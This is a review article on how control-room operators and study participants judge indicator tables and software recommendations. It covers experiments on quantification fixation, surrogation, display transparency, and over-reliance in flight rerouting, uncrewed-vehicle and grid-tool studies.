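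A longer table can make the recommendation harder to check again. With 20 strategies and five indicators, making sure that no other strategy dominates the recommended one can take 95 comparisons, and few people will make that many ten minutes before a deadline. The table still contains all the information they need, as the written directions through the maze did. Placing the strongest alternative beside the recommendation would make the check much shorter.

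An indicator helps an operator reject bad advice only if it is easier to check than the decision is to make, and if the check can show that the recommendation is wrong. Some easy checks can't do this. An operator can see in a second that 88% is below 100%, but the figure looks just as good when the forecast behind it is wrong. Comparing the figure with a live reading would be nearly as quick and could reveal the error.

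## Do numbers persuade beyond what they show?

Operators can go wrong even when every number on the screen is accurate, by giving the numbers more weight than they deserve. Experiments on this have shown how numbers sway the impressions and choices of students, online participants and visitors to university labs. None involved people who run technical systems or tested whether people could reject wrong advice from software, so any conclusions about control rooms are predictions.

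### Robots that explain themselves in numbers

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, asked 179 people to imagine being stranded on another planet while robots fetched their food across rolling boulders and a river of lava. Participants watched videos of three robots, each succeeding once and failing once. The robots made the same moves and differed only in the text on the screen. One robot's text gave a reason for each move, another's just stated the move ("I will move right"), and the third's was numbers without labels.

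The numbers were action values (estimates of future reward). The program always picked the move with the highest value, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

Ninety-six participants were students on an AI course who had already taken exams on reinforcement learning. The other 83 were online workers who said they knew nothing about programming or AI. Everyone ranked the robots, without ties, on how understandable, intelligent and friendly each one seemed, how confident they felt in its ability, and how willing they were to give it another chance after a failure.

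Overall, people ranked the robot that gave reasons first and the one that showed numbers last, so they did not simply favor numbers. Intelligence was the exception. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the bare statements, yet ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent. The online workers preferred the bare statements to the numbers on the other four qualities, but had no clear preference on intelligence.

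Their written comments suggest why. Students tended to take the numbers as proof that the robot followed a method. One wrote that "under-the-hood math" made the robot more trustworthy, and others expected to use the numbers for debugging someday, although they couldn't understand them yet. That hope was mostly misplaced, because action values show which move the program rates highest but not why. Some online workers were impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers. One explained, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

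Ehsan and colleagues call this "unwarranted faith in numbers". The comments support that for some participants, but the paper doesn't report how many. The rankings are weaker evidence than they look, because the robots behaved identically and people who thought them equally intelligent still had to rank them. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how they ranked the robot with numbers on intelligence, so it is uncertain whether AI training makes people think such a robot is more intelligent. Participants also did not have to decide whether to follow a robot.

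The explanation that people liked best also has a problem, because its reasons, unlike the numbers, did not come from the calculation that chose the moves. A separate language program trained on human explanations produced the reasons.

Like the numbers in this study, an unexplained action value of 41.7 would probably make the software look more capable to a dispatcher without helping them judge the recommendation. "Peak loading 98%" is easier to understand, but an operator may still take it as a sign of careful calculation.

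Ehsan and Riedl (2024) warn in a companion article, *Explainability pitfalls*, that a dishonest designer could exploit this faith in numbers by showing manipulated ones. They suggest training people to recognise such traps and prompting them with what-if questions, but have not tested either remedy.

### Favouring whatever has a number

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) measured choices rather than impressions, which the robot study had measured, in 21 experiments with over 23,000 people. Participants usually chose between two options, each better on a different attribute. The researchers randomly varied which attribute appeared as a number and which appeared as words, symbols or a bar.

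In one experiment, a hotel with five stars cost $400 a night and a hotel with three stars cost $100. Half of the 1,000 online participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The better hotel attracted 51.6% of the first group but only 33.0% of the second. Chang and colleagues call this pattern *quantification fixation*, and it appeared in many kinds of choice:

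| Option | Chose it when its strong point was a number | Chose it when its weak point was a number |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site with better connections | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee more likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker with the better maths score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with the better finance score | 56.0% | 25.9% |

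The shifts range from 12 to 30 percentage points. The last row comes from a representative sample of 602 US adults, who chose which charity would receive a real dollar.

The effect also appeared when the screen showed the numerical score each verbal description stood for, which suggests that people weren't simply unsure what the words and symbols meant. People also didn't seem to read a number as a hint that the attribute mattered more. In a choice between restaurants, about as many people called cost the more important attribute when cost was shown as a number as when travel time was.

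Chang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to *comparison fluency*, the ease of comparing numbers. To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two park projects, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. With easy scores such as 75/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial project when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% when efficiency was. With awkward scores such as 51/68, which is the same proportion, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%. The paper describes the effect as weaker with awkward scores, but it reversed slightly, possibly because people avoid numbers that are hard to use.

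In the national sample, the effect was larger among people who felt more comfortable with numbers, but scores on a test of numerical skill made no detectable difference. Control room engineers are presumably very comfortable with numbers, so they may be more susceptible than the average participant.

The evidence is unusually consistent, though it all comes from one team. An attempt to repeat the charity experiment through social media ads recruited only 236 of a planned 1,000 people. The shift was in the same direction, 48.3% against 35.6%, but was not quite statistically significant.

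### Delay in minutes, hardship in words

The promotion experiment (fourth row of the table) is the most useful for designing an operator's screen because it had two further groups. When both attributes were shown as numbers, 27.9% chose the employee more likely to advance. When both were in words, 32.7% did, which is not a significant difference. Showing only one attribute as a number moved choices away from both figures.

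A table made entirely of indicators should therefore not produce this distortion among its own columns. The risk arises when some of what matters is in numbers and the rest is in words. Here is an invented choice for a train dispatcher:

| Plan | Total delay | Passenger hardship |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 minutes | High, some passengers miss the last train home |
| B | 55 minutes | Low |

More dispatchers would probably choose plan A from this table than from one that also gave hardship as a number, such as 60 stranded passengers against none. They might still be right to choose A, since the experiments show only that the format can shift the choice when the facts stay the same.

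The same could happen when the software shows only one plan. In another of the hotel experiments, people saw a single hotel and decided whether to book it. They were more inclined to book the expensive, highly rated hotel when only its rating was given as a number than when only its price was. A dispatcher who sees only plan A, with its short delay given in minutes and its hardship described in words, may be too ready to accept it.

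Much of the evidence that could expose a wrong recommendation reaches the operator in words. A colleague may say that a weather front seems to be moving in faster than forecast, while the table shows 88%. If quantification fixation carries over to control rooms, the operator will give the warning too little weight. Rerunning the simulation with the front arriving an hour earlier would turn the warning into a number the operator can compare with the 88%.

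No study has tested these predictions on operators, and there are reasons to expect smaller effects. Most participants in the existing studies were making an unfamiliar choice with little at stake, whereas dispatchers have trained priorities and rules. Operators also won't trade off some concerns against performance indicators. For example, an operator who hears that a crew is working on a busbar will not weigh the crew's safety against two points of line loading.

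When an attribute can't sensibly be expressed as a number, Chicago Booth's research summary *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* advises presenters to stress how large the difference is. "Some passengers miss the last train home" conveys the size of a difference better than the label "high".

### Precise numbers and big numbers

The way a figure is displayed can also affect how convincing it looks. In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), the psychologists Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found that people take a precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is confident. An operator might likewise assume that a forecast shown as 88.37% is more certain than one shown as 88%, although both figures could come from the same calculation and be off by ten points.

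Experts may react differently. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues reported in *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (2016) that very precise opening offers in price negotiations worked on amateurs but could backfire with experts. An experienced grid operator knows that nobody can forecast line loading to a hundredth of a percentage point, and might trust a tool less if it shows that many digits. Whether the extra digits raise or lower trust, they don't help the operator choose, so it is safer to leave them out.

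Precision doesn't seem to cause quantification fixation, however. Chang and colleagues gave some participants a restaurant's price as $35 and others a range of $25 to $45, and the effect persisted with both. Showing line loading as "88% to 103%" would give operators important information about uncertainty, but it probably wouldn't stop them from giving loading too much weight relative to factors described in words.

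The choice of unit can matter too. He, Kuang and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in January 2026, *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making*. Participants estimated a company's profit and recommended how much to invest in it. Some saw its past finances in big numbers with small units, and others the same amounts in small numbers with big units. The big numbers led to higher estimates and larger recommended investments, a tendency known as the *numerosity heuristic*. This happened when participants expected the researchers to judge them on the procedure they had followed, but the unit made no significant difference when they had to justify how their decision served the organisation's goals.

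A delay of 12,000 passenger-minutes is the same as 200 passenger-hours, but it may feel worse. If the software gives delay in minutes and cost in millions of euros, a dispatcher could take delay too seriously and cost too lightly. Using the same units for every option does not solve this, because the distortion is in how the dispatcher weighs delay against cost. The finding on justification suggests asking dispatchers why a plan serves passengers, not just whether they followed the steps, though nobody has tried this in a control room.

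### When the measure replaces the goal

A different problem is that a number captures only part of the hardship. Sixty stranded passengers could be commuters near a taxi rank or families with small children on a freezing platform. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call it *surrogation* when managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in for a goal and treat it as the goal itself.

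The proposed mechanism is *attribute substitution*, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, instead of "Will this plan keep the grid secure?", an operator may answer "Is the highest loading below 100%?", which leaves out voltage and stability, among other things. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found more surrogation when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a goal than when it depended on several.

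An experiment with 80 online workers suggests how strongly pay can affect such choices. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019), participants played the manager of a city's water treatment plant and chose among nine ways of cutting costs, which saved different amounts and lowered water quality to different degrees. All nine met the numerical standard for water quality, but participants read a warning that poorer water could seriously harm the very young, the old and the sick. Half of the participants received fixed pay and the other half received a fifth of the savings. On Akinyele's nine-point scale of surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a difference of about one standard deviation. Whether the scenario described the city council as rigid or flexible had no significant effect.

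This difference is large, but it may not be surrogation. Participants with a bonus earned more by saving more, so they could have pursued savings for the money while understanding that savings were not the goal. Operators who get a bonus for punctuality might do the same, which is a good reason not to tie pay to the indicators on the screen.

*Surrogation*, an abstract on measurement and mental effort, reports that the mere presence of a measure is enough to make managers surrogate, even without any pay attached. This matters more for control rooms than the effect of pay, because the indicators are on the screen all day. A dispatcher who watches total delay may start skipping stops to reduce it, leaving passengers on the platform. Showing missed connections and skipped stops as well might help, although the finding about several measures concerned pay.

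Taking more time to think may also reduce surrogation. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* recorded brain activity while people considered measures and goals, and found that slower responses and more brain activity went with less surrogation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that operators with minutes to decide may be more prone to it than those planning the next day.

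Involving people in setting goals also seems to help. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, managers who took part in selecting a strategy surrogated less. Akinyele, summarising that work, adds that just discussing the strategy may not be enough. Grid operators who help decide what a loading limit is for might therefore remember its limitations better than those who are simply given it. More flexible measurement systems can also reduce surrogation, but *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found this only when the business environment was changing quickly and investment decisions had opportunity costs.

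In practice, managers do not always lose sight of the goal. FM Magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics*, an August 2026 article by researchers, draws on two case studies in the medical devices industry. The managers there had to reconcile competing demands on cost, quality and service, and tried to keep the purpose of the measures in mind. Operators also work with competing indicators, which may help them remember that no single one covers the whole job. Case studies can't show how often managers succeed, but they are a useful check on experiments in which people use an unfamiliar measure for a few minutes.

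### The case for numbers

Replacing the numbers with words would not solve these problems. An operator can see how far apart two plans are from 88% and 92%, but not from "low loading" and "moderate loading". Numbers also make trade-offs explicit, which would be hard to weigh from adjectives alone. In the earlier example with three strategies, B's loading is four points lower than A's and it costs €30,000 less, but it needs three more switching actions.

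Quantification fixation arises because numbers are easy to compare, and that ease can improve decisions when the number measures the right thing. In the experiment with maths scores, participants hired a worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. They saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and an angle-judging game, one as a number and the other as a bar. The maths score better predicted trivia performance, and participants earned an average of $0.28 when it was shown as a number, against $0.26 when the angles score was. He and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people found better production strategies when their performance measures included forward-looking information. For control rooms, this suggests using the clearest numbers for the indicators that best predict trouble, which may not be the easiest to calculate.

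A grid company can also check numbers against the next day's readings, which it cannot do with a phrase like "comfortable margin". After a few hundred evenings, it may find that the forecasts run three points too low on windy days, and correct for this. The readings cover only the plan that the operator chose, but the company can rerun its simulations of the rejected plans with the actual wind to see whether one would have been better.

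## How well do people choose between options scored on indicators?

The closest tests of indicator-based recommendations simulate rerouting flights around storms, choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions, and planning truck deliveries. In each, software recommends an option, the screen shows figures such as delay, fuel or revenue, and a rule fixed in advance determines which option is best. The advice is sometimes wrong. The participants were novices, either trained in the laboratory for about an hour or recruited online, so the results can only suggest how operators would choose.

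### Rerouting flights around a storm

Traffic managers spread flights across the airspace so that no part gets too crowded, and reroute them when storms close the usual routes. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) simulated this job for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their 16 participants came from an FAA research centre but had no experience with traffic-management tools.

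In each scenario, a storm had closed the planned route of five flights, and participants had four minutes to move each flight to one of six other routes. Four figures described a route: the severity of the weather, the number of aircraft in the participant's own airspace, the number in the neighbouring centre's airspace, and the delay in minutes. A weighted sum turned these into a score:

score = 8.1 × (70 − weather) + 14 × (20 − own traffic) + 9 × (20 − neighbour's traffic) + 7.4 × (20 − delay)

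Here are two invented routes:

| Route | Weather | Own traffic | Neighbour's traffic | Delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20 | 6 | 8 | 5 min | 820 |
| G | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 min | 792 |

G has better weather, but F scores better overall because it has less traffic and a shorter delay. One more aircraft in the participant's own airspace worsens the score as much as nearly two minutes of delay. The researchers chose the weights with help from traffic-management experts, and meant weather to matter most and the participant's own traffic second. But over the full range of values, delay can change the score by 222 points and own traffic by only 196, which shows how hard it is to see priorities in a formula. Participants learned how the scoring worked, but had to weigh the four figures in their heads and saw the scores only after each scenario.

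In eight of the ten scenarios, a tool marked one or three of the routes as recommended. The figures for these routes appeared immediately. To see those for any other route, participants had to click on it and wait three seconds. The wait imitated computing time and was meant to discourage people from checking every route. With one recommendation per flight, opening every alternative would have taken 75 of the 240 seconds, and participants lost at least 500 points if they ran over time.

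A reliable tool recommended the best route for four of the five flights and the second-best for the other. An unreliable tool recommended only the second- or third-best route. Participants also had to report crowded sectors and sort incoming messages, each four times in quiet scenarios and ten times in busy ones. Half of the participants received extra training on when the tool was reliable.

| What varied | Effect on the score | F(1,14) | p |
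|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the tool | Higher with the reliable tool | 43.63 | < 0.001 |
| Workload | Lower in busy scenarios | 52.77 | < 0.001 |
| One or three recommendations | No overall difference | 0.07 | 0.796 |
| Extra training | No significant overall difference | 3.35 | 0.089 |
| Reliability and workload together | Poor advice did more harm in busy scenarios | 7.24 | 0.018 |
| Reliability and number together | One recommendation was better only if the tool was reliable | 11.07 | 0.005 |
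| Training and workload together | Training helped only in busy scenarios | 13.29 | 0.003 |

(F compares an effect with the random variation in the data, and p is the probability of an effect at least this large if there were really none.)

### Why poor advice hurt busy people most

In quiet scenarios, participants given a poor recommendation had time to open the alternatives and find a better route. In busy ones, the figures for the recommended route were already on the screen, but checking each alternative took time away from other tasks. Woroch and colleagues conclude that busy participants had to rely on the tool. Participants also reported that they were more likely to use a suggested route when busy (6.63 on a ten-point scale) than when not (4.75). Lack of time is a plausible explanation, but it remains an inference because Woroch and colleagues do not report how many alternatives people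 opened.

In a follow-up, Woroch and Zingale (2019), in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, compared eight new novices with eight from the first experiment. Scores again fell with an unreliable tool and with high workload, but the extra drop when the two were combined was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.069). The samples are small and overlap, so the follow-up neither confirms nor refutes the first result.

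The possible scores in a scenario ranged from 2,895 to 4,425, and the actual scores from 3,975 to 4,325. The gap between the highest and lowest actual scores is 70 points per flight, equivalent to about nine minutes of delay. Nobody did disastrously, but the experiment can't show whether people would have refused a really bad route, because none was recommended.

The 2017 report also omits how often people accepted the wrong routes. It gives only scores and people's own ratings of how much they relied on the tool. A low score could come from following poor advice or from rejecting it and choosing something worse.

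### One recommendation or three?

When the tool was reliable, participants scored higher with one recommendation than with three (p = 0.039). Woroch and colleagues write in their discussion that three recommendations were better when the tool was unreliable, but the difference in their test was not significant (p = 0.264).

The experiment was also not a fair test of whether a list helps, because the list never included a better route than the single recommendation in the other condition. If the single recommendation was the third-best route, the list contained the third-, fourth- and fifth-best. A shortlist with different kinds of plan on it, like that of GridOptions, might contain the right option even when the software's top-ranked plan is wrong.

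Listing three recommendations instead of one saved time because people could see the figures for two more routes without waiting. That may be why time pressure rose less in busy scenarios when people had three recommendations. But they rated the tool's performance higher when it gave only one (5.65 versus 5.06).

### What the extra training changed

The tool used one of two algorithms. According to the training slides, the developers had built one with United Airlines for its eastbound flights and the other with JetBlue for its westbound flights. Each was reliable only in the direction it was built for. Only the eight participants with extra training knew this, and they kept a reference card while they worked.

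In busy scenarios, the trained participants scored higher than the other eight (p = 0.010). In quiet scenarios, and in those without recommendations, the groups did about equally well. The trained participants also rated the tool's suggestions at 7.19 when it was reliable and 4.03 when it was not, while the others rated them at 5.46 and 4.75. The trained participants had learned when to expect good advice, so they could focus their checking on the other scenarios. This seems more useful than the general warning everyone received that the tool makes mistakes. But the groups were small, and real tools rarely have such a neat pattern of errors.

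### Plan A or plan B

Larger experiments use a military task in which the participant sends an uncrewed vehicle on a mission. The software recommends one vehicle as plan A and offers another as plan B. Researchers vary the display's transparency, meaning how much it shows of the software's reasons and predictions.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested 193 students and members of the public in Australia, who each chose vehicles for 120 missions. The screen showed three indicators for each vehicle: the time to reach the target area, how easily others could detect it, and its fuel use. Lower was better on all three. The screen also showed each indicator's weight for the mission, such as 45%, 45% and 10%. In effect, the right vehicle was the one that did better on indicators that together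 made up more than half of the total weight, no matter how much better it did.

Storms and other conditions on a vehicle's path changed its figures. The software sometimes overlooked one of these or miscalculated its effect, which could make it recommend the wrong vehicle. Here is an invented case:

| Indicator | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 45% | 44 min (software shows 40) | 42 min | 2 (software shows 1) |
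| Detectability | 45% | 35 | 25 | 2 |
| Fuel | 10% | 20 | 30 | 1 |

Vehicle 1 would need 30 minutes in good weather. A storm adds 14 minutes, but the software adds only 10. It therefore rates vehicle 1 as faster and recommends it, because vehicle 1 then scores better on indicators that carry 55% of the weight. Vehicle 2 is actually better on indicators that carry 90% of the weight.

The error affects both the recommendation and the indicator that supports it, as a bad wind forecast would on a power grid. But the participants could catch it, because the map on the same screen showed the storm and its correct effect.

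The medium display showed only the software's final figure for each indicator, 40 minutes in this case. The high-transparency display also showed how the software had reached it, so a participant could compare the "+10" on the chart with the "+14" on the map.

| Result | Medium display | High-transparency display |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan accepted and numbers judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Wrong plan refused, with the more reliable software | 67% | 65% |
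| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |

The fuller display made people faster and reduced their workload, but it did not help them reject wrong plans. With the more reliable software, which gave accurate figures on 90% of missions, people accepted about a third of the wrong plans with either display.

Some participants used less reliable software, which gave accurate figures on only 65% of missions. Among them, those with the fuller display refused 76% of the wrong plans. Gegoff and colleagues think that people checked less when the software was usually right, which agrees with research on learned carelessness. The evidence for this is thin. The effect of reliability on refusals did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = 0.12), and each person with the more reliable software saw at most 12 wrong plans.

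In the study in the first row of the table, participants had to judge whether the software's numbers were accurate as well as choose a plan. If someone accepted a correct plan but wrongly called its numbers inaccurate, the response was counted as a failure, even though they had followed the advice. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the fuller display prevented the under-reliance that usually comes with unreliable software, but some of the gain may have come from better judgments about the numbers, without changing which plans people chose.

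### Better discrimination without more refusals

A later experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), avoids this problem by counting only which plan people chose. In it, 131 students each had 200 missions, half with a simple display and half with a detailed one. They had 25 seconds to decide on each, and the software recommended the wrong vehicle in a quarter of the missions.

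With the detailed display, people accepted more of the right plans (p < 0.001), decided faster and reported less workload. They refused wrong plans about as often as they did without it. This result is harder to attribute to a lack of data, because each person saw about 25 wrong recommendations with each display.

Sensitivity to the difference between right and wrong advice rose significantly, but the criterion also moved towards accepting advice. These results sound contradictory, but an invented example shows how they fit together:

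| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Detailed | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

In this example, people accept ten percentage points more of the right plans, while over-reliance, the share of wrong plans they accept, stays at 30%. They have therefore become better at telling right plans from wrong ones. They also accept more plans overall, which makes the criterion more negative. The paper describes this shift as a bias towards agreeing with the software, so a reader who saw only the shift might think that over-reliance had increased.

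This result is better than that of the used-car experiment, where fuller displays made people accept more advice, both right and wrong. For a grid operator, accepting more right plans could mean fewer unnecessary payments to power stations, but it would not reduce the number of bad switching plans accepted.

### Why the experiments disagree

In other experiments, transparency has either helped or hindered people in refusing wrong proposals. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment in which more transparency helped people both accept right proposals and refuse wrong ones. By contrast, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, also with uncrewed vehicles, more transparency made people refuse fewer wrong plans and become worse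 at telling right plans from wrong ones.

The studies disagree partly because "high transparency" can mean very different things on the screen. Many of these experiments follow a three-level model that Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. The first level shows the software's proposed action, the second adds its reasons, and the third adds predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. Gegoff and colleagues compared a display that already gave the software's final figures with one that also showed the calculations behind them. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft started from a display that gave neither, so their participants had more to gain from the added information.

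How the display presents its reasons also matters. Gegoff and colleagues used symbols and bar charts, and think this is why their participants became faster and felt their workload was lower. Most earlier displays used text, which takes longer to read, and some experiments with them found slower decisions or no reduction in workload.

Displays also differ in whether they let people verify the advice. "Vehicle 1 arrives first because its route is shorter" gives a reason but leaves out the miscalculated storm delay, whereas a participant can check "storm: +10 minutes" against the map. Both displays would count as transparent, yet the first could easily make people refuse the advice less often and the second more often. This may explain some of the conflict, but an experiment would have to compare the two kinds of reason directly to confirm this.

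Displays of uncertainty have also had mixed effects. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), the software offered a first choice and a fallback for each mission, at three levels of transparency. A 2020 experiment by Stowers and colleagues used a similar task. Both included notes about uncertain conditions, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in both experiments more transparency improved people's use of the advice without lengthening decisions or increasing workload. By contrast, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding information about uncertainty did not raise trust further. That need not be a failure, since an honest statement of uncertainty should sometimes make people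 more doubtful.

### The same numbers without a recommendation

If recommendations make people check less, it might be better to show only the numbers and let people choose for themselves. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students, who each did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. Some saw no extra figures from the software, some saw its final figures, and others also saw how it had calculated them.

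People chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. The recommendation was right 82.5% of the time, so people who had it also did better than the software alone. This is unusual, because in many experiments on AI advice, people would have scored higher by accepting all of it. Here they did better than the software by rejecting some of its wrong recommendations.

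When there was a recommendation, people with extra figures chose better than people without them (p = 0.01). When there was no recommendation, the figures made no significant difference. The effect of the figures did not differ significantly between these two conditions (p = 0.28), so the results don't show that the figures help only alongside a recommendation.

Removing the recommendation made people slightly better at judging whether the software's figures were accurate, from 93% to 94% correct. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to less than one mission in 60, which is little reason to withhold recommendations to make people check the figures.

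The 93% is impressive. The figures were wrong on 35% of missions, and half of those errors were too small to change which vehicle was best. Even if every misjudgment had been a missed error, people would have caught 80% of the wrong figures on average. But after every mission they had to say whether the figures were accurate, and then they were told the answer. Operators are rarely asked this or given feedback so quickly. The correct information was also on the same screen, and people had up to a minute with little else to do. Novices can catch errors in indicators under these conditions, but the FAA results suggest that they would catch fewer if checking took longer and they had other tasks.

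### Distrusting a tool and still doing worse

In the vehicle and flight-route studies, participants could only accept an option or choose another. But a plan can also be partly wrong, and then the person has to repair it. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) asked 247 online participants to check plans for sending trucks to delivery regions. Each region had a known value for each type of truck, and a truck could visit at most two or three neighbouring regions. The aim was to maximise revenue.

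Participants checked, and could change, plans from four supposedly different tools. The plans achieved 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible revenue. Participants had a map, a table of values and unlimited time.

Participants trusted the perfect tool more than the worst one (p = 0.02), and they tended to rank the more accurate of the four tools higher afterwards. So they noticed that some plans were poor, but their own final plans were still significantly worse whenever the tool was imperfect (p < 0.001). Frame and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the tool's plan, starting from it and changing it too little.

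Anchoring may well have played a part, but the experiment can't establish that. Participants given a perfect plan could score 100% by leaving it unchanged, while those given a poor one had to solve a hard problem, so a less accurate tool would lead to lower scores even if nobody was anchored. The experiment also had no group that planned without any tool, so it doesn't show whether a poor plan was worse than none.

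People also did not simply copy the tool's plans. If they had, the tool's accuracy would have fully determined their scores, but it explained less than 4% of the variation in the first two rounds and had no significant effect in the last two. Average scores in the four rounds ranged from about 73% to 77%, compared with the 70% that accepting every plan would have earned. Checking the plans raised scores by only a few points on average, probably because people made some good plans worse as well as improving bad ones.

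Lower trust therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions. An operator may rightly doubt a switching plan and still be unable to improve it, especially in the time available. Software that lets the operator test a change and see the new indicator values would help more than a warning to be careful.

People who said they were familiar with algorithms or with route planning trusted the tools more and scored lower. These were online participants rating their own knowledge, so the finding is weak evidence about professional dispatchers. Still, it is a reason not to assume that confidence with software protects people from its errors.

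### How much detail to show

Frame and colleagues also tested which explanations of the software people prefer. Before the task, participants saw a written description of the method, a flowchart, worked tables, or no explanation. Afterwards they saw all three explanations and ranked them. In the rankings, 40% put the written description first, 32% the flowchart and 28% the tables. But when participants described their preference in their own words, the tables were the most popular, with 40%. They found the flowchart hardest to understand. The paper does not report whether any of the explanations helped people correct a plan, which matters most to a designer. A general description of the method is unlikely to have shown anyone which truck was in the wrong region.

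The 2025 experiment with uncrewed vehicles gives better evidence, because it varied the detail shown for each decision:

| Measure | No extra figures | Final figures only | Figures and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

The display with only the final figures was the slowest and most tiring to use, although it showed less information than the one with the calculation. To check a figure such as 40 minutes, participants had to find the storm on the map and redo the calculation themselves. When the calculation was on the screen, they only had to compare two numbers. They also trusted the display with the calculation more (2.57 against 2.14 out of 5), but did not choose significantly better with it.

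Most tables of indicators resemble the middle column. A cell with "88%" gives the final figure for line loading but not the wind forecast used to calculate it. Adding "forecast wind: 900 MW" would make the table longer, but operators might be able to check the result faster because they could compare the forecast directly with a live reading of, say, 1,200 MW. Listing every input would again create too many cells, so the designer would have to choose the inputs that most often go wrong.

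## What have control-room studies found?

Professional operators know their own grid, airspace or plant, so they might catch errors that novices miss. They might also ignore good advice because they have managed without it for years. Studies in real and simulated control rooms give some evidence that operators ignore good advice, but very little that they catch errors novices would miss, mainly because researchers have rarely given operators wrong advice.

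### Power grid: eight operators and GridOptions

When Viebahn and colleagues evaluated GridOptions, TenneT's tool for finding switching strategies that relieve congestion, it had only eight users, all senior operators. All eight took part, one at a time, in the control room. Each worked through 11 small tasks while the researchers noted whether they needed help. Nobody failed a task. Four needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. All eight also filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance.

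Three of them came back for a second session, in which they carried out a few larger tasks in their own way and then rated the tool:

| Measure | Score, from 0 to 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the small tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0.0 | 3 |

Viebahn and colleagues chose two of the three participants because those two had done excellently on the small tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings. The third had done less well. The usability score therefore comes mostly from people who already used the tool with ease.

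A workload score of exactly zero is implausible for control-room work and probably reflects easy test tasks. The researchers plan to use it as a baseline for later versions of the tool, but it is a poor one because no later version can score lower.

The trust score is moderate, and it is based on a questionnaire that asked about confidence in AI decision support in general as well as willingness to use GridOptions every day. The operators had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but fairly positive about what it could do for their work.

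In recordings of the second session, the three operators started by choosing the day and data version, the only choice that affects the figures on every later screen. They then went through the overview table and the line loadings twice, first to see when and where the default strategy would leave lines overloaded, then to pick the best of the tool's strategies and check it. They looked at the substation drawing last, and sometimes skipped it because they already knew the switching actions.

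The operators came closest to checking the recommendation when they looked at the line loadings a second time. They could then notice if a strategy that looked acceptable in the overview put the highest loading on an underground cable, which tolerates less overload than an overhead line. But they could not detect a bad forecast this way, because both tables use the same forecast. None of the 20 steps that Viebahn and colleagues list involves a source outside the tool. Koster notes that operators ordinarily need information spread across several systems, so the test itself may have kept their attention on one screen.

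All three operators took nearly the same route through the tool, the one its designers had expected. This suggests the layout works as intended, but operators would look just as consistent if they all followed the tool to a poor strategy. Viebahn and colleagues point out that no test situation contained a poorer solution from the AI. The study therefore can't show whether operators over-rely on GridOptions.

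A test with poor advice would be hard to arrange at TenneT. The operators know every strategy on the tool's fixed shortlist and help to revise the list, so they would immediately notice one added for the test. Researchers would have to get the tool to recommend a familiar strategy when it is unsuitable, for example by giving the tool a forecast that live readings contradict.

### Power grid: one engineer and a tool he mostly ignored

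In another grid study, much of the advice was poor, but there was only one participant. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. ACAT is a prototype that uses a neural network to recommend how to prepare a grid for the loss of a line or transformer. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the participant as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience of real-time control-room work.

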